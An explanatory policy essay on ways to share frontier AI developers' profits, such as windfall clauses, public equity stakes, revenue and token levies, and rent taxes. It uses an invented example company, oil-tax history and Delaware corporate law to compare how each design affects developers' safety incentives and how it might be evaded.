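# Sharing the Profits of Frontier AI: Windfall Clauses, Public Stakes, Royalty Pools, Data Dividends and Court Awards as Levers on Developers

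## What a windfall-sharing claim is

A windfall-sharing claim is a right held by people outside a company to part of its earnings or value. The right can rest on a contract, a tax, a licence or a court order. In the AI debate, the companies are the frontier developers, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI systems. The claimants may be a country's whole population, writers and artists whose work was used as training data, or someone who wins a lawsuit against a developer.

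Most arguments for such claims are about fairness and economic disruption. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists typical aims: to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, to ease the harm from jobs lost to automation, and to compensate the people whose labour and creativity the systems draw on. Some supporters also hope that developers who must share their winnings will be more careful in pursuing them. That is a separate argument, since a claim could pay out large sums without changing the developer's conduct.

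### Revenue, profit, equity and rent

Revenue is the money customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after costs. A company can have high revenue and still lose money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was only heading for its first profitable quarter by May 2026, when its revenue was approaching $47 billion a year. Profit also depends partly on accounting choices. When Anthropic announced that quarter's profit, many industry watchers suspected careful bookkeeping ahead of its sale of shares to the public, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*.

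Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Shareholders can sell their shares, receive part of any dividend (cash the company chooses to pay its owners) and usually vote. Buyers price shares on what they expect the company to earn in future, so equity can be worth a great deal long before the company makes much profit. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made one percent of the company worth $15 billion.

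Economic rent is income above what it took to bring something to market. Suppose an oil field produces barrels at a cost of $20 each, including the return its investors required, and sells them for $80. The other $60 is rent. A government can tax much of it and the owner will still pump, which is why economists often favor taxing rent. The idea is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows in advance which developer will succeed. If investors back ten laboratories and expect nine to fail, the tenth has to earn enough to cover all ten. Some of what looks like rent once a laboratory has succeeded was therefore needed to attract the investment.

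### Why a few firms might earn so much

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, gives the fullest early account of why AI wealth might become concentrated in a few places. A handful of firms already had unusual access to research talent, data and computing power. Digital products cost a lot to develop but comparatively little to supply to each additional customer, which favours the firms with the most customers. If an AI system can apply what it learns in one field to another, data from every field becomes more valuable to a firm that works in all of them, which gives large companies an advantage over specialists. Automation may also shift income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already a small group.

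O'Keefe and colleagues qualified this argument. If AI skills transfer badly between fields, each industry might end up with its own monopoly. If systems learn to manage with less data, holding a lot of it becomes less of an advantage.

A simpler doubt is that a technology can create enormous value while its makers capture little, if competition forces them to pass the gains to customers through low prices. The losses at xAI are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a company spending early to earn later. Prospect adds that some of the industry's money circulates within it, since the chipmaker Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips. It also says a state that took a share of the boom might end up owning part of some very expensive loss-makers.

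### From a principle to a Senate bill

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought this was compatible with commerce, because a firm could honour the principle by adopting a windfall clause. Shareholders would receive profits in the ordinary way up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity. The promise would cost firms almost nothing, since hardly any would expect to reach the ceiling, but it would be valuable to everyone else if one did.

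For a few years nobody took this further, partly because it was unclear whether company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could lawfully agree to it. Cullen O'Keefe researched the question as an intern at Bostrom's institute in 2018 and concluded that they could, as O'Keefe recounts in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* (2020). O'Keefe then led the 2020 report that developed the idea into a contract under which a firm's obligations rise as its profits grow relative to the world economy.

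By 2026 politicians and companies were talking about ownership instead. OpenAI had called for a public wealth fund, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he also wanted public equity, but a smaller share, and that President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the public.

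Bostrom's argument was that a windfall clause was cheap because the windfall was remote, but by then this had changed. A company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars can no longer give away half of itself, or even a twentieth, as a gesture toward an unlikely future.

### The instruments

Five kinds of claim recur in the proposals:

- A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large.
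- A public stake gives the public shares in a developer, usually through a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets and pays out or spends the returns.
- A royalty pool is a common fund into which AI companies pay for the use of works and data, and which its managers divide among rights holders by a formula.
- A data dividend is a regular payment to all members of the public for the data from which companies built their AI systems.
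- Disgorgement is a court order to hand over profits made through a wrong.

Ordinary corporate tax is the existing alternative to all of these. In *The Windfall Clause*, the short paper that preceded the report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) grant that taxation might be better overall. They argue for the clause because willing firms can adopt it without the political majorities that tax reform needs, and because its money can cross borders.

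### How a claim might change a developer's conduct

A windfall-sharing claim can reduce what a developer gains by being first. If it will keep only half of an enormous profit, it may have less reason to take risks to get there. How much less depends on the size of the share and on the developer's motives. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to a windfall clause always to have a reason to earn more, because a firm without one would look for ways around the clause. People who want the prestige of being first, or who fear what a rival would do with powerful AI, keep most of their motive even when they expect less profit.

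A claim can carry control rights, meaning powers to decide or block something in the company, such as a vote, a board seat or a veto. Under Bernie Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use the public's voting shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The windfall clause carries no control rights. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said the project dealt with the benefits of advanced AI and left the question of who controls it to others.

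A claim on a company's profits can quite easily be separated from control over it. Companies issue shares without votes, and governments sometimes hold a "golden share", which typically brings a veto and little or no income. So when a profit claim that carries votes restrains a developer, a veto without the money might have done the same.

Payment can also depend on conduct. A developer might owe a lower rate after passing an outside safety audit, or a higher one after concealing an accident. Disgorgement already works like this, since a court orders it only when it finds a wrong. But someone has to observe the conduct and measure it in a way the developer cannot easily game. A payment that is the same for careful and reckless developers gives them no reason to become more or less careful.

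The holder of a claim may have something to withhold, though the general public, as the beneficiary of a windfall clause, does not. A publisher that owns the rights to an archive can refuse to license it, or set conditions, financial or otherwise, before it agrees. Once a developer has trained a system on the archive, a refusal affects only later systems. *Democratising AI* treats it as an open question whether contributors should receive anything further as a system goes on producing value after training. One author's refusal has almost no effect on a developer, so holders need to act together.

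A claim can also give the developer influence over its holder, because a holder whose income rises with the developer's growth may come to protect that growth. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues against the Sanders bill on the ground that it would give the government great power over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. Altman has proposed handing 5 percent of OpenAI to a national fund. Prospect suspects that he sees an advantage in this, since a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be slow to regulate the companies behind them.

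The magazine draws a parallel with Norway, whose oil fund manages well over $2 trillion and whose government still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. The parallel is weak evidence by itself, because countries without such a fund also drill, and Norway's fund invests in thousands of companies around the world, so its value hardly depends on the next Norwegian well. The value of a fund made of AI companies' own shares would depend directly on how those companies perform.

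Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow [AI] down", but his plan would also give the public a financial interest in AI companies' growth. His proposed fund would begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 from a 5 percent annual dividend, with health care and housing to follow if the companies keep growing. A commission that blocked a lucrative product would cut its own beneficiaries' payments. Those people would also bear the harm if the product were dangerous, but they would notice a smaller cheque more easily than an accident that never happened.

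### What a race is

A race, in this debate, is a competition in which developers give up safety to reach powerful AI first. Safety work takes time, skilled people and computing power that could make the next system more capable, so a developer that does it falls behind one that does not. If most of the reward goes to whoever arrives first, and each developer expects the others to skimp on safety, it makes sense for each to skimp too, even if all would prefer that everyone took care. Developers who consider themselves more responsible than their rivals may skimp more readily, since they can tell themselves that winning is the safe outcome. Much of the damage from a bad accident would fall on people who were never competing.

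O'Keefe suggested in passing, without testing the idea, that a credible promise to share could show countries that they have more to gain from cooperating than from racing. Sharing could also have the opposite effect. If only the more conscientious developers accept a claim, and it slows them down, the lead passes to those who refused. O'Keefe and colleagues list staying competitive with non-signers among the requirements for a good clause. A government that owns part of its national companies may also want them to beat foreign ones. Prospect speculates that a public stake might encourage the United States to ban Chinese competitors' models.

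### Five questions for any claim

The instruments differ in so many ways that it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Who pays? It may be the company, or its existing shareholders, whose portions shrink when it issues new shares, or its customers through higher prices.
2. On what? The base is the quantity on which someone calculates the claim, such as profit, revenue, shares or units of use.
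3. When? The trigger is the event or threshold at which the claim starts to pay.
4. To whom? The money may go to citizens, governments, charities, rights holders or plaintiffs, in one country or in all.
5. With what rights besides money? The holder may have a vote, a veto, a right to inspect, a power to refuse, or nothing.

Anthropic's plan is a good first test case. In October 2026 the company said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (Pollard and Grantham-Philips 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Those shares are worth about $75 billion at November's valuation and would come out of existing shareholders' portions, so the payer and the base are fairly clear.

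The timing is looser because the money might come from selling shares or, later, from dividends. Anthropic mentioned traditional nonprofits and "specific populations" as possible recipients but settled on neither. It also described the fund as an entity within the company. If so, people outside Anthropic have a pledge but no vote, veto or enforceable right.

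## Choosing what the claim is paid on

Anthropic's accounts for July to September 2026 show a profit of about $2.5 billion, a loss of $567 million or a loss of $23.3 billion, depending on the measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The $2.5 billion comes from applying Anthropic's published adjusted margin of 15 percent to that revenue. This margin leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The $23.3 billion is the net loss, and most of it is an accounting charge for the rise in value of the company's convertible notes, which can be exchanged for shares.

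A right to 1 percent of Anthropic's profit would have paid $25 million for that quarter or nothing, depending on how profit was defined. A right to 1 percent of revenue would have paid $170 million. One percent of the shares was worth $15 billion at November's valuation. The first trades were 34 percent above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), so the same 1 percent gained about $5 billion in a morning.

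OpenAI would have owed nothing on a profit-sharing claim under any definition of profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The loss grew even though revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue is a more reliable basis for a claim than profit, but revenue figures can also mislead. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026). Annualized revenue is projected from recent sales, so a contract that pays on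 revenue should refer to sales already made.

### The example company

Real developers' figures change every quarter, so the comparison from here on uses an invented developer, called the example company. In an ordinary year it has revenue of $200 billion, a profit of $40 billion and a market value of $2 trillion. In a windfall year it has revenue of $3 trillion, a profit of $1.5 trillion and a market value of $30 trillion. In a bad year its revenue is still $200 billion, but it loses $40 billion and its market value halves to $1 trillion.

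A levy on units of use could be charged per token. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. Suppose the example company sells only tokens, at an average of $2 per million. It then sells 100 quadrillion in an ordinary year, and a levy of 2 cents per million tokens equals 1 percent of the price.

| One percent of | Ordinary year | Windfall year | Loss-making year |
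|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $0.4 billion | $15 billion | nothing |
| Revenue | $2 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| Shares (value of the holding) | $20 billion | $300 billion | $10 billion |
| Units of use (2 cents per million tokens) | $2 billion | $30 billion if the token price holds | $2 billion |

The share figures look so large because they describe an asset received once, while the other rows describe yearly payments. If the example company paid out its whole profit as dividends, a holder of 1 percent of the shares would receive $0.4 billion in the ordinary year, the same as from a 1 percent profit share. The rest of the $20 billion is what investors would pay for the profits they expect later. That is why Bernie Sanders, whose bill would take half of the largest developers' shares, told the Senate that stock was "far more valuable" than profits, as Thomson Reuters quotes him.

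The amount a token levy raises depends on the price of tokens, which nobody can forecast. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. If the example company's price had fallen to 50 cents per million tokens by the windfall year, it would be selling 6 quintillion tokens, and the 2-cent levy would raise $120 billion, or 4 percent of revenue. If better models had instead pushed the price up to $8, the same levy would raise only $7.5 billion. A designer can avoid this by charging a percentage of the tokens' price, but the levy would then be a revenue royalty.

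Rates on different bases are not comparable, either. In the ordinary year, a 10 percent profit share and a 2 percent revenue royalty both raise $4 billion. In the windfall year, the profit share raises $150 billion and the royalty $60 billion. In the loss-making year, the profit share raises nothing, while the royalty still raises $4 billion. Anyone mainly concerned with an extreme windfall will prefer a claim on profit, while rights holders who need regular income will probably prefer one on revenue.

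### A safety test under each base

Suppose that in an ordinary year the example company can run a $1 billion safety test before it releases a new model. The test would delay the release, which would cost $3 billion in sales and, because most expenses continue during the delay, $2 billion in profit. Testing would therefore cost the company $3 billion in total. The company expects the test to catch faults that would otherwise drive customers away and cost it, on average, $10 billion in sales and $3.1 billion in profit. Less of each lost sale is lost profit in this case because departing customers free up computing power. A company that owes nobody a share would gain $100 million by testing, so it would run the test.

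If outsiders receive 10 percent of profit, they carry a tenth of the $3 billion cost and take a tenth of the $3.1 billion gain. The company comes out $90 million ahead, so it still tests. Testing would also leave it ahead if outsiders received 50 or 90 percent, because a profit share reduces the company's cost and gain in the same proportion.

With a 2 percent royalty on revenue, which raises the same $4 billion in an ordinary year, the company pays the whole $1 billion for the test. It saves $60 million in royalties on the sales it misses during the delay, but it owes $200 million on the $10 billion of sales it would have lost without the test. Testing leaves it $40 million worse off, so if it cares only about money, it skips the test.

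But a royalty doesn't always make a developer less careful. Suppose the faults would have led to $2.98 billion in court damages and no lost customers. A company that owes no royalty would lose $20 million by testing, but one that owes 2 percent would gain $40 million, because it pays no royalty on the delayed sales and keeps the full benefit of avoiding the damages. At rates like these, a royalty changes the decision only when the gains and losses from testing are nearly equal, and it can change it in either direction. A levy per token works in much the same way, but safety testing means running a model through huge numbers of prompts, so a levy that counted the developer's own use of its model would also charge it for testing.

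A profit share also loses its neutrality if the company can't deduct the cost of the test. A contract might base payments on "adjusted" profit, which excludes the safety test as a one-off expense. The example company would then bear the test's full $1 billion cost and nine tenths of the cost of the delay, $2.8 billion in total, but keep only $2.79 billion of the gain. It would skip the test because running it would lose the company $10 million. Similarly, a developer in OpenAI's position, with no profit to deduct from, pays for the whole test today and shares the benefit later, unless the contract lets it carry losses forward or refunds part of them.

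Shares avoid the problem of definitions. If the public owns a tenth of the company, the other owners bear nine tenths of the test's cost and keep nine tenths of any savings, however the accountants classify them.

Still, this shows only that some bases don't change the company's own calculation, which already left out harm to people who can't make the company pay. If a failure would also cost strangers $50 billion that they couldn't recover, a profit share leaves the company as indifferent to that loss as it was before.

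### How a tax on rent can leave investment alone

A claim on rent alone protects investment for the same reason it protects the safety test. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define the normal return as the return investors need, allowing for risk. Taxing the normal return stops some projects, but taxing only rent, the return above that level, stops none.

In theory, a cash-flow tax can tax only the rent. The company deducts the full cost of each investment in the year it spends the money, cannot deduct interest, and pays tax on what comes in. If the rate is 50 percent, the government in effect puts up half the money and takes half the proceeds. An investor who would have put in $100 and got back $150 now puts in $50 and gets back $75, which is the same rate of return on a smaller stake.

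A claim on profits can deter investment if it ignores losses. Suppose ten laboratories cost $10 billion each, and investors expect one to succeed and return $120 billion, a gain of 20 percent on the $100 billion invested. If a government taxes the winner's $110 billion profit at 50 percent and ignores the nine failures, it collects $55 billion. The investors are left with $65 billion, so nobody funds the laboratories. If the government instead refunds half of what every laboratory spends and later takes half of the $120 billion return, it and the investors each contribute $50 billion and collect $60 billion. The investors still gain 20 percent.

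Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice, and that a winner's rent is hard to distinguish from payment for risk. The second problem is probably more awkward for AI, since a windfall-sharing claim almost by definition comes after everyone knows who won.

American politics is partly moving away from a rent tax. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes plans from Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden to stop data-centre owners from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that companies pay payroll tax on workers but get tax breaks for buying machines (*Why We Need to Tax AI*, 2026). However, immediate deduction makes a profit tax neutral towards investment, and the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours neutral taxes, defends it on those grounds. Warren's objection still has merit, because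 a company that also deducts the interest on the loan that paid for the equipment gets better than neutral treatment.

### The evidence from oil

Governments have tried versions of this on oil, with very different designs. The US crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 was, despite its name, a tax on price. It accompanied the removal of price controls on American oil, which President Carter began in 1979 and President Reagan finished in 1981. Producers paid between 30 and 70 percent of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price set in law, with the lowest rate on newly discovered oil. The tax depended little on what a barrel cost to produce, so it could make expensive barrels no longer worth producing.

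Salvatore Lazzari, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, estimated in 2006 that the tax had cut American oil production by between 1.2 and 8 percent from 1980 to 1988. The range is wide because little was known about how strongly producers respond to price. Nirupama Rao's 2018 study of individual Californian wells is more precise. A 10 percent fall in the after-tax price reduced output by about 3 to 4 percent, and hardly any wells shut down altogether. So the tax reduced production moderately, but the study covers only existing wells in one state and can't settle how much new drilling the tax prevented.

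Lazzari estimates that the tax raised about $80 billion, against a forecast of $393 billion, mostly because oil prices fell instead of rising. Because producers could deduct the tax from their taxable income, the Treasury's net gain was only about $38 billion. Congress repealed the tax in 1988. Anyone who sizes a public programme by a forecast of AI profits should expect errors on this scale.

Norway takes 78 percent of the profit from its oil fields and still has many companies willing to drill. It lets them deduct their costs and shares their losses. From 2005 the state refunded the tax value of exploration costs in cash, so a newcomer with no income could recover 78 percent of the cost of a dry well. Since 2022 the larger of its two oil taxes has worked as a cash-flow tax, under which companies deduct investment at once and receive a payment for losses the following year.

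Exploration rose from about a dozen wells in 2005 to 65 in 2009. Oil prices were also much higher for most of that time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the refund. There is better evidence from 2020 that companies respond to the details of a tax. Norway temporarily let them deduct more than they had spent, and they hurried to submit development plans before the offer closed at the end of 2022. Companies evidently can still invest under a 78 percent tax, and small departures from neutral treatment can shift a lot of that investment.

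The comparison with AI is limited because an oil field can't leave Norway, but a developer that expects to earn the same rent wherever it trains its models can avoid even a perfectly designed rent tax by moving. A tax that doesn't affect whether a developer invests can therefore still affect where it invests.

### Moving profit out of reach

A company can shift profit to a low-tax country without moving its engineers, by transferring its patents or models to a subsidiary there and paying the subsidiary to use them. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies shifted 36 percent of the profits they made abroad to tax havens in 2015. Shifting profit should be easier for AI developers than for most firms, because they own very little that has to stay in one place.

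Costs can also use up a developer's profit. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing power and own part of the company. I know of no evidence that they overcharge. But if a supplier that was also a shareholder raised its prices, profit would shift from the developer to the supplier, and outsiders with a claim on the developer's profit would receive less.

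Norway dealt with the equivalent problem in oil by having a public board set a "norm price" for crude. Companies pay tax as if they had sold at that price, even when they sold to their own affiliates for less. This works because crude oil has a world market to compare with. No such benchmark exists for the use of a frontier model inside its developer's own group.

Revenue is harder to manipulate in these ways, because inflated costs don't reduce it and an outside customer's payment is easy to trace. But companies can still manipulate it through bundles and sales to affiliates. A company that includes AI in an office package can decide how much of the price is for AI. Charging the levy on tokens avoids the bundling problem, because the company's computers count them whatever the customer pays. But the company also decides what a token is. By cutting text into longer pieces, it could halve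 the number of tokens, and with it a levy per token, without changing the service. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the conservative think tank American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify one token in the first place.

Shares in the parent company are probably the hardest claim to evade. Their price reflects the whole group's profits, whichever country the accountants book them in. To get around the claim, owners would have to move the valuable business into a company in which the claimants hold no shares, or issue new shares cheaply to themselves. Courts have long experience with both tactics.

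### The tax proposals as choices of base

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, calling it a reasonable solution even though it was against his economic interest (Osmonbekov 2026, in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The example company would pay $6 billion in an ordinary year, $90 billion in a windfall year and $6 billion in a loss-making one. The tax would have cost Anthropic about $510 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly doubling its operating loss unless customers had paid more.

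Amodei's later proposals are vaguer about the tax base. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Unlike a tax on companies, a capital gains tax falls on investors, and only when they sell shares at a profit, so founders who never sell can put it off for decades. The economic framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month lists capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes and levies on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", as possible funding sources. It proposes them only if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. It also promises that Anthropic will pay its fair share, but it is hard to hold the company to that promise until a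 tax base is chosen.

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would charge large developers 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, with rates that rise as unemployment rises above 5 percent. Casar said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that the double measure is meant to stop companies gaming the definition of a token. The example company would pay on its revenue, because the revenue measure comes to $6 billion and the token measure to $4 billion. The token measure would apply only if the company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, as might happen if it gave most of them away inside another product. The revenue measure also covers some transactions with affiliates,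 which closes one of the gaps above.

Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax in the near term only on final consumers. When one business buys AI from another, a tax on the sale adds to the buyer's costs, and if the buyer sells its own AI product, that sale is taxed again. Brookings, which published their paper, calls for exempting sales between businesses for this reason. By contrast, Casar's office says his tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax break companies get for automating work (Rep. Greg Casar's office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)), which it can do only if it makes AI more expensive for employers. Whether Casar's tax is a mistake depends on whether Congress wants to share AI's profits or slow its use.

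Senator Brian Schatz's draft, which Kumaresan (2026) describes in *AI Tax Coming?*, would put a progressive, non-deductible tax on AI companies' revenue. The Treasury lost about half of the oil tax to deductions, and making this tax non-deductible would avoid that loss.

Warren's plan combines several tax bases. She would raise taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, strengthen the minimum tax on corporations with billion-dollar profits, and tax the wealth of the richest Americans, which for AI founders is mostly the value of their shares. A wealth tax reaches gains that a capital gains tax misses, because owners owe it even if they don't sell. She would also add an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more.

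Electricity use is easy to meter and hard to hide, but it follows profit only loosely. Representative Andrea Salinas expects a similar tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion a year from the country's larger data centres, according to Leddy. If the example company used ten times as much electricity in its windfall year as in an ordinary one, its bill under such a tax would rise tenfold while its profit rose nearly fortyfold. The tax would also fall on data centres that lose money, and it could push investment abroad, a concern the Tax Foundation has raised about the Warner and Wyden plans.

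## Writing a windfall clause

Unlike a tax, a windfall clause needs only a company willing to sign and another party to contract with. O'Keefe and colleagues drafted theirs in 2020 as a contract between a developer and a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it or pass it on. As the other party to the contract, the distributor could sue if the company later refused to pay.

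### The trigger and the brackets

A company starts paying under the clause when its annual profit before income tax exceeds a set share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. O'Keefe's group preferred a share to a fixed sum because a profit that seems extraordinary today might look ordinary in a much larger economy.

A formula called the windfall function turns a company's annual profit into a payment. One illustrative version works like income tax. A company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. Each rate applies only to its own slice, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

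To put the example company through these brackets, assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its size in the mid-2020s.

| Slice of profit | Rate | Owed in the ordinary year ($40 billion profit) | Owed in the windfall year ($1.5 trillion profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | nothing | nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | nothing | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | nothing | $60 billion |
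| Above $12 trillion | 50% | nothing | nothing |
| Total | | nothing | $70.8 billion |

In the ordinary year the company is worth $2 trillion and owes nothing, and it would still owe nothing if its profit tripled. In the windfall year it owes 4.7 percent of its profit, less than half of what a plain 10 percent profit share would raise. The percentage climbs quickly as profit grows further, and a company whose profit equalled 2 percent of gross world product would owe about a tenth of that profit.

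The windfall payment also depends heavily on the size of the world economy, because the clause measures profits as a share of gross world product. A company that earned $1.5 trillion from AI would probably have made the world richer too. If gross world product had grown by a quarter, to $150 trillion, the same profit would only just reach the 1 percent line, and the company would owe $13.5 billion instead of $70.8 billion. Growth can therefore shrink the money available for uses such as retraining or a basic income.

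O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1 percent bracket partly so that companies would make small payments before large ones. This would give the distributor some practice and give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco was profitable enough to owe anything. Apple's profit, about 0.06 percent of gross world product, was too low.

They offered these numbers as a proof of concept and listed several alternatives. The payment could depend on a company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders, although the company might then owe money in a year without profit. It could take the form of shares, perhaps through bonds that turn into shares only after a windfall. Or the contract could cap what each investor may earn and give away the rest. OpenAI has used versions of the last two.

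### Choosing who receives the money

The 2020 report outlines three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants wherever they did the most good. A Windfall Trust would make everyone alive an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

Split equally among about 8 billion people, the example company's $70.8 billion comes to less than $9 each, which would matter to very few of them and wouldn't be worth hiring a lawyer over. An expert fund would have the staff and budget to pursue a company that underpaid, but its managers would control an enormous amount of other people's money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that several managers should have to approve each grant and that none should approve grants mainly benefiting their own country.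 They also suggest, borrowing from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, that the fund's charter give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little reason to do so.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost behind Bostrom's point that the promise is cheap while a windfall is remote. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discounted those payments by 10 percent a year, multiplied by the 1 percent chance, and put the cost of signing at about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in cash that year.

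In return, the company would get goodwill from customers and might find it easier to hire. Many AI researchers care what their employers do, and the report cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. A company that had promised to share might also face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar in 1946, when its profits from the atomic bomb programme had become a political problem, by offering the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

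A company that signs a windfall clause gets the benefits early and bears the costs late, if at all. This makes signing attractive, but less so to a company that expects a windfall. O'Keefe's group acknowledge this and add that signing should count as mild evidence that a company does not expect one. The companies that matter most are therefore the hardest to recruit, and they become harder to recruit as they succeed.

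If the example company's directors see a 10 percent chance that the windfall year arrives in ten years and then repeats indefinitely, the cost of signing, calculated by the same method, rises to about $25 billion, more than half of an ordinary year's profit. Reputation alone would hardly justify that. The later section on race models covers whether a company might also gain because its rivals sign.

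### Whether directors can bind the company

A shareholder could object that the directors had no right to promise away future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues answer mainly with Delaware law, since a large share of big American corporations are registered there. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts defer to directors who decide carefully and have no personal interest in the outcome. A charitable gift must also be reasonable in size, and judges use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 percent of annual taxable income, as a guide.

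A payment under the 20 or 50 percent bracket could break that limit. The legal argument is that a court should look at what directors expected the promise to cost when they made it. The report compares it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Zuckerberg eventually made over $5 billion from them before tax, which would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size, but the options were reasonable pay when granted.

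The argument is strong for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the chance rises. The example company's promise would have an expected cost of $25 billion, about six times the guideline for an ordinary year. Directors could still defend the promise, but they would have to show a benefit on that scale.

O'Keefe's group think a shareholder would have only about three years from the signing to sue over the clause, because a Delaware court has ruled that carrying out an old contract is not a new wrong. Even if the shareholder was right, judges are reluctant to cancel an innocent third party's contract rights. They have done so when the third party shared in the directors' misconduct, as in the takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Judges might therefore be less willing to protect a distributor run by the company's own executives than an independent one.

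The distributor must also be able to enforce the company's promise. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, so the distributor could agree to do something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's part in them. American courts commonly enforce promises to charities, but California and New York require the charity to have acted on the promise, which is another reason for the distributor to begin work early.

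All of this is reasoning by analogy from cases about museum donations, mergers and ship charters. The paper also states that its authors are not experts on Chinese law, under which several important developers operate.

### Ways around the clause

A company might avoid a windfall clause by assigning its AI profits to a subsidiary that never signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign and that the clause count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. But if the parent gives its shareholders direct ownership of the AI business, the profits then belong to a separate company, so the contract also has to bind any successor that takes over the business.

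A developer would find it harder to profit from selling its models to an outsider. The sale price counts as profit, and the directors shouldn't accept less than the models are worth to the company, so the distributor gets its share whether the company keeps the models or sells them. But if the same shareholders own both companies, they lose nothing by selling too cheaply, so the contract should require an independent valuation.

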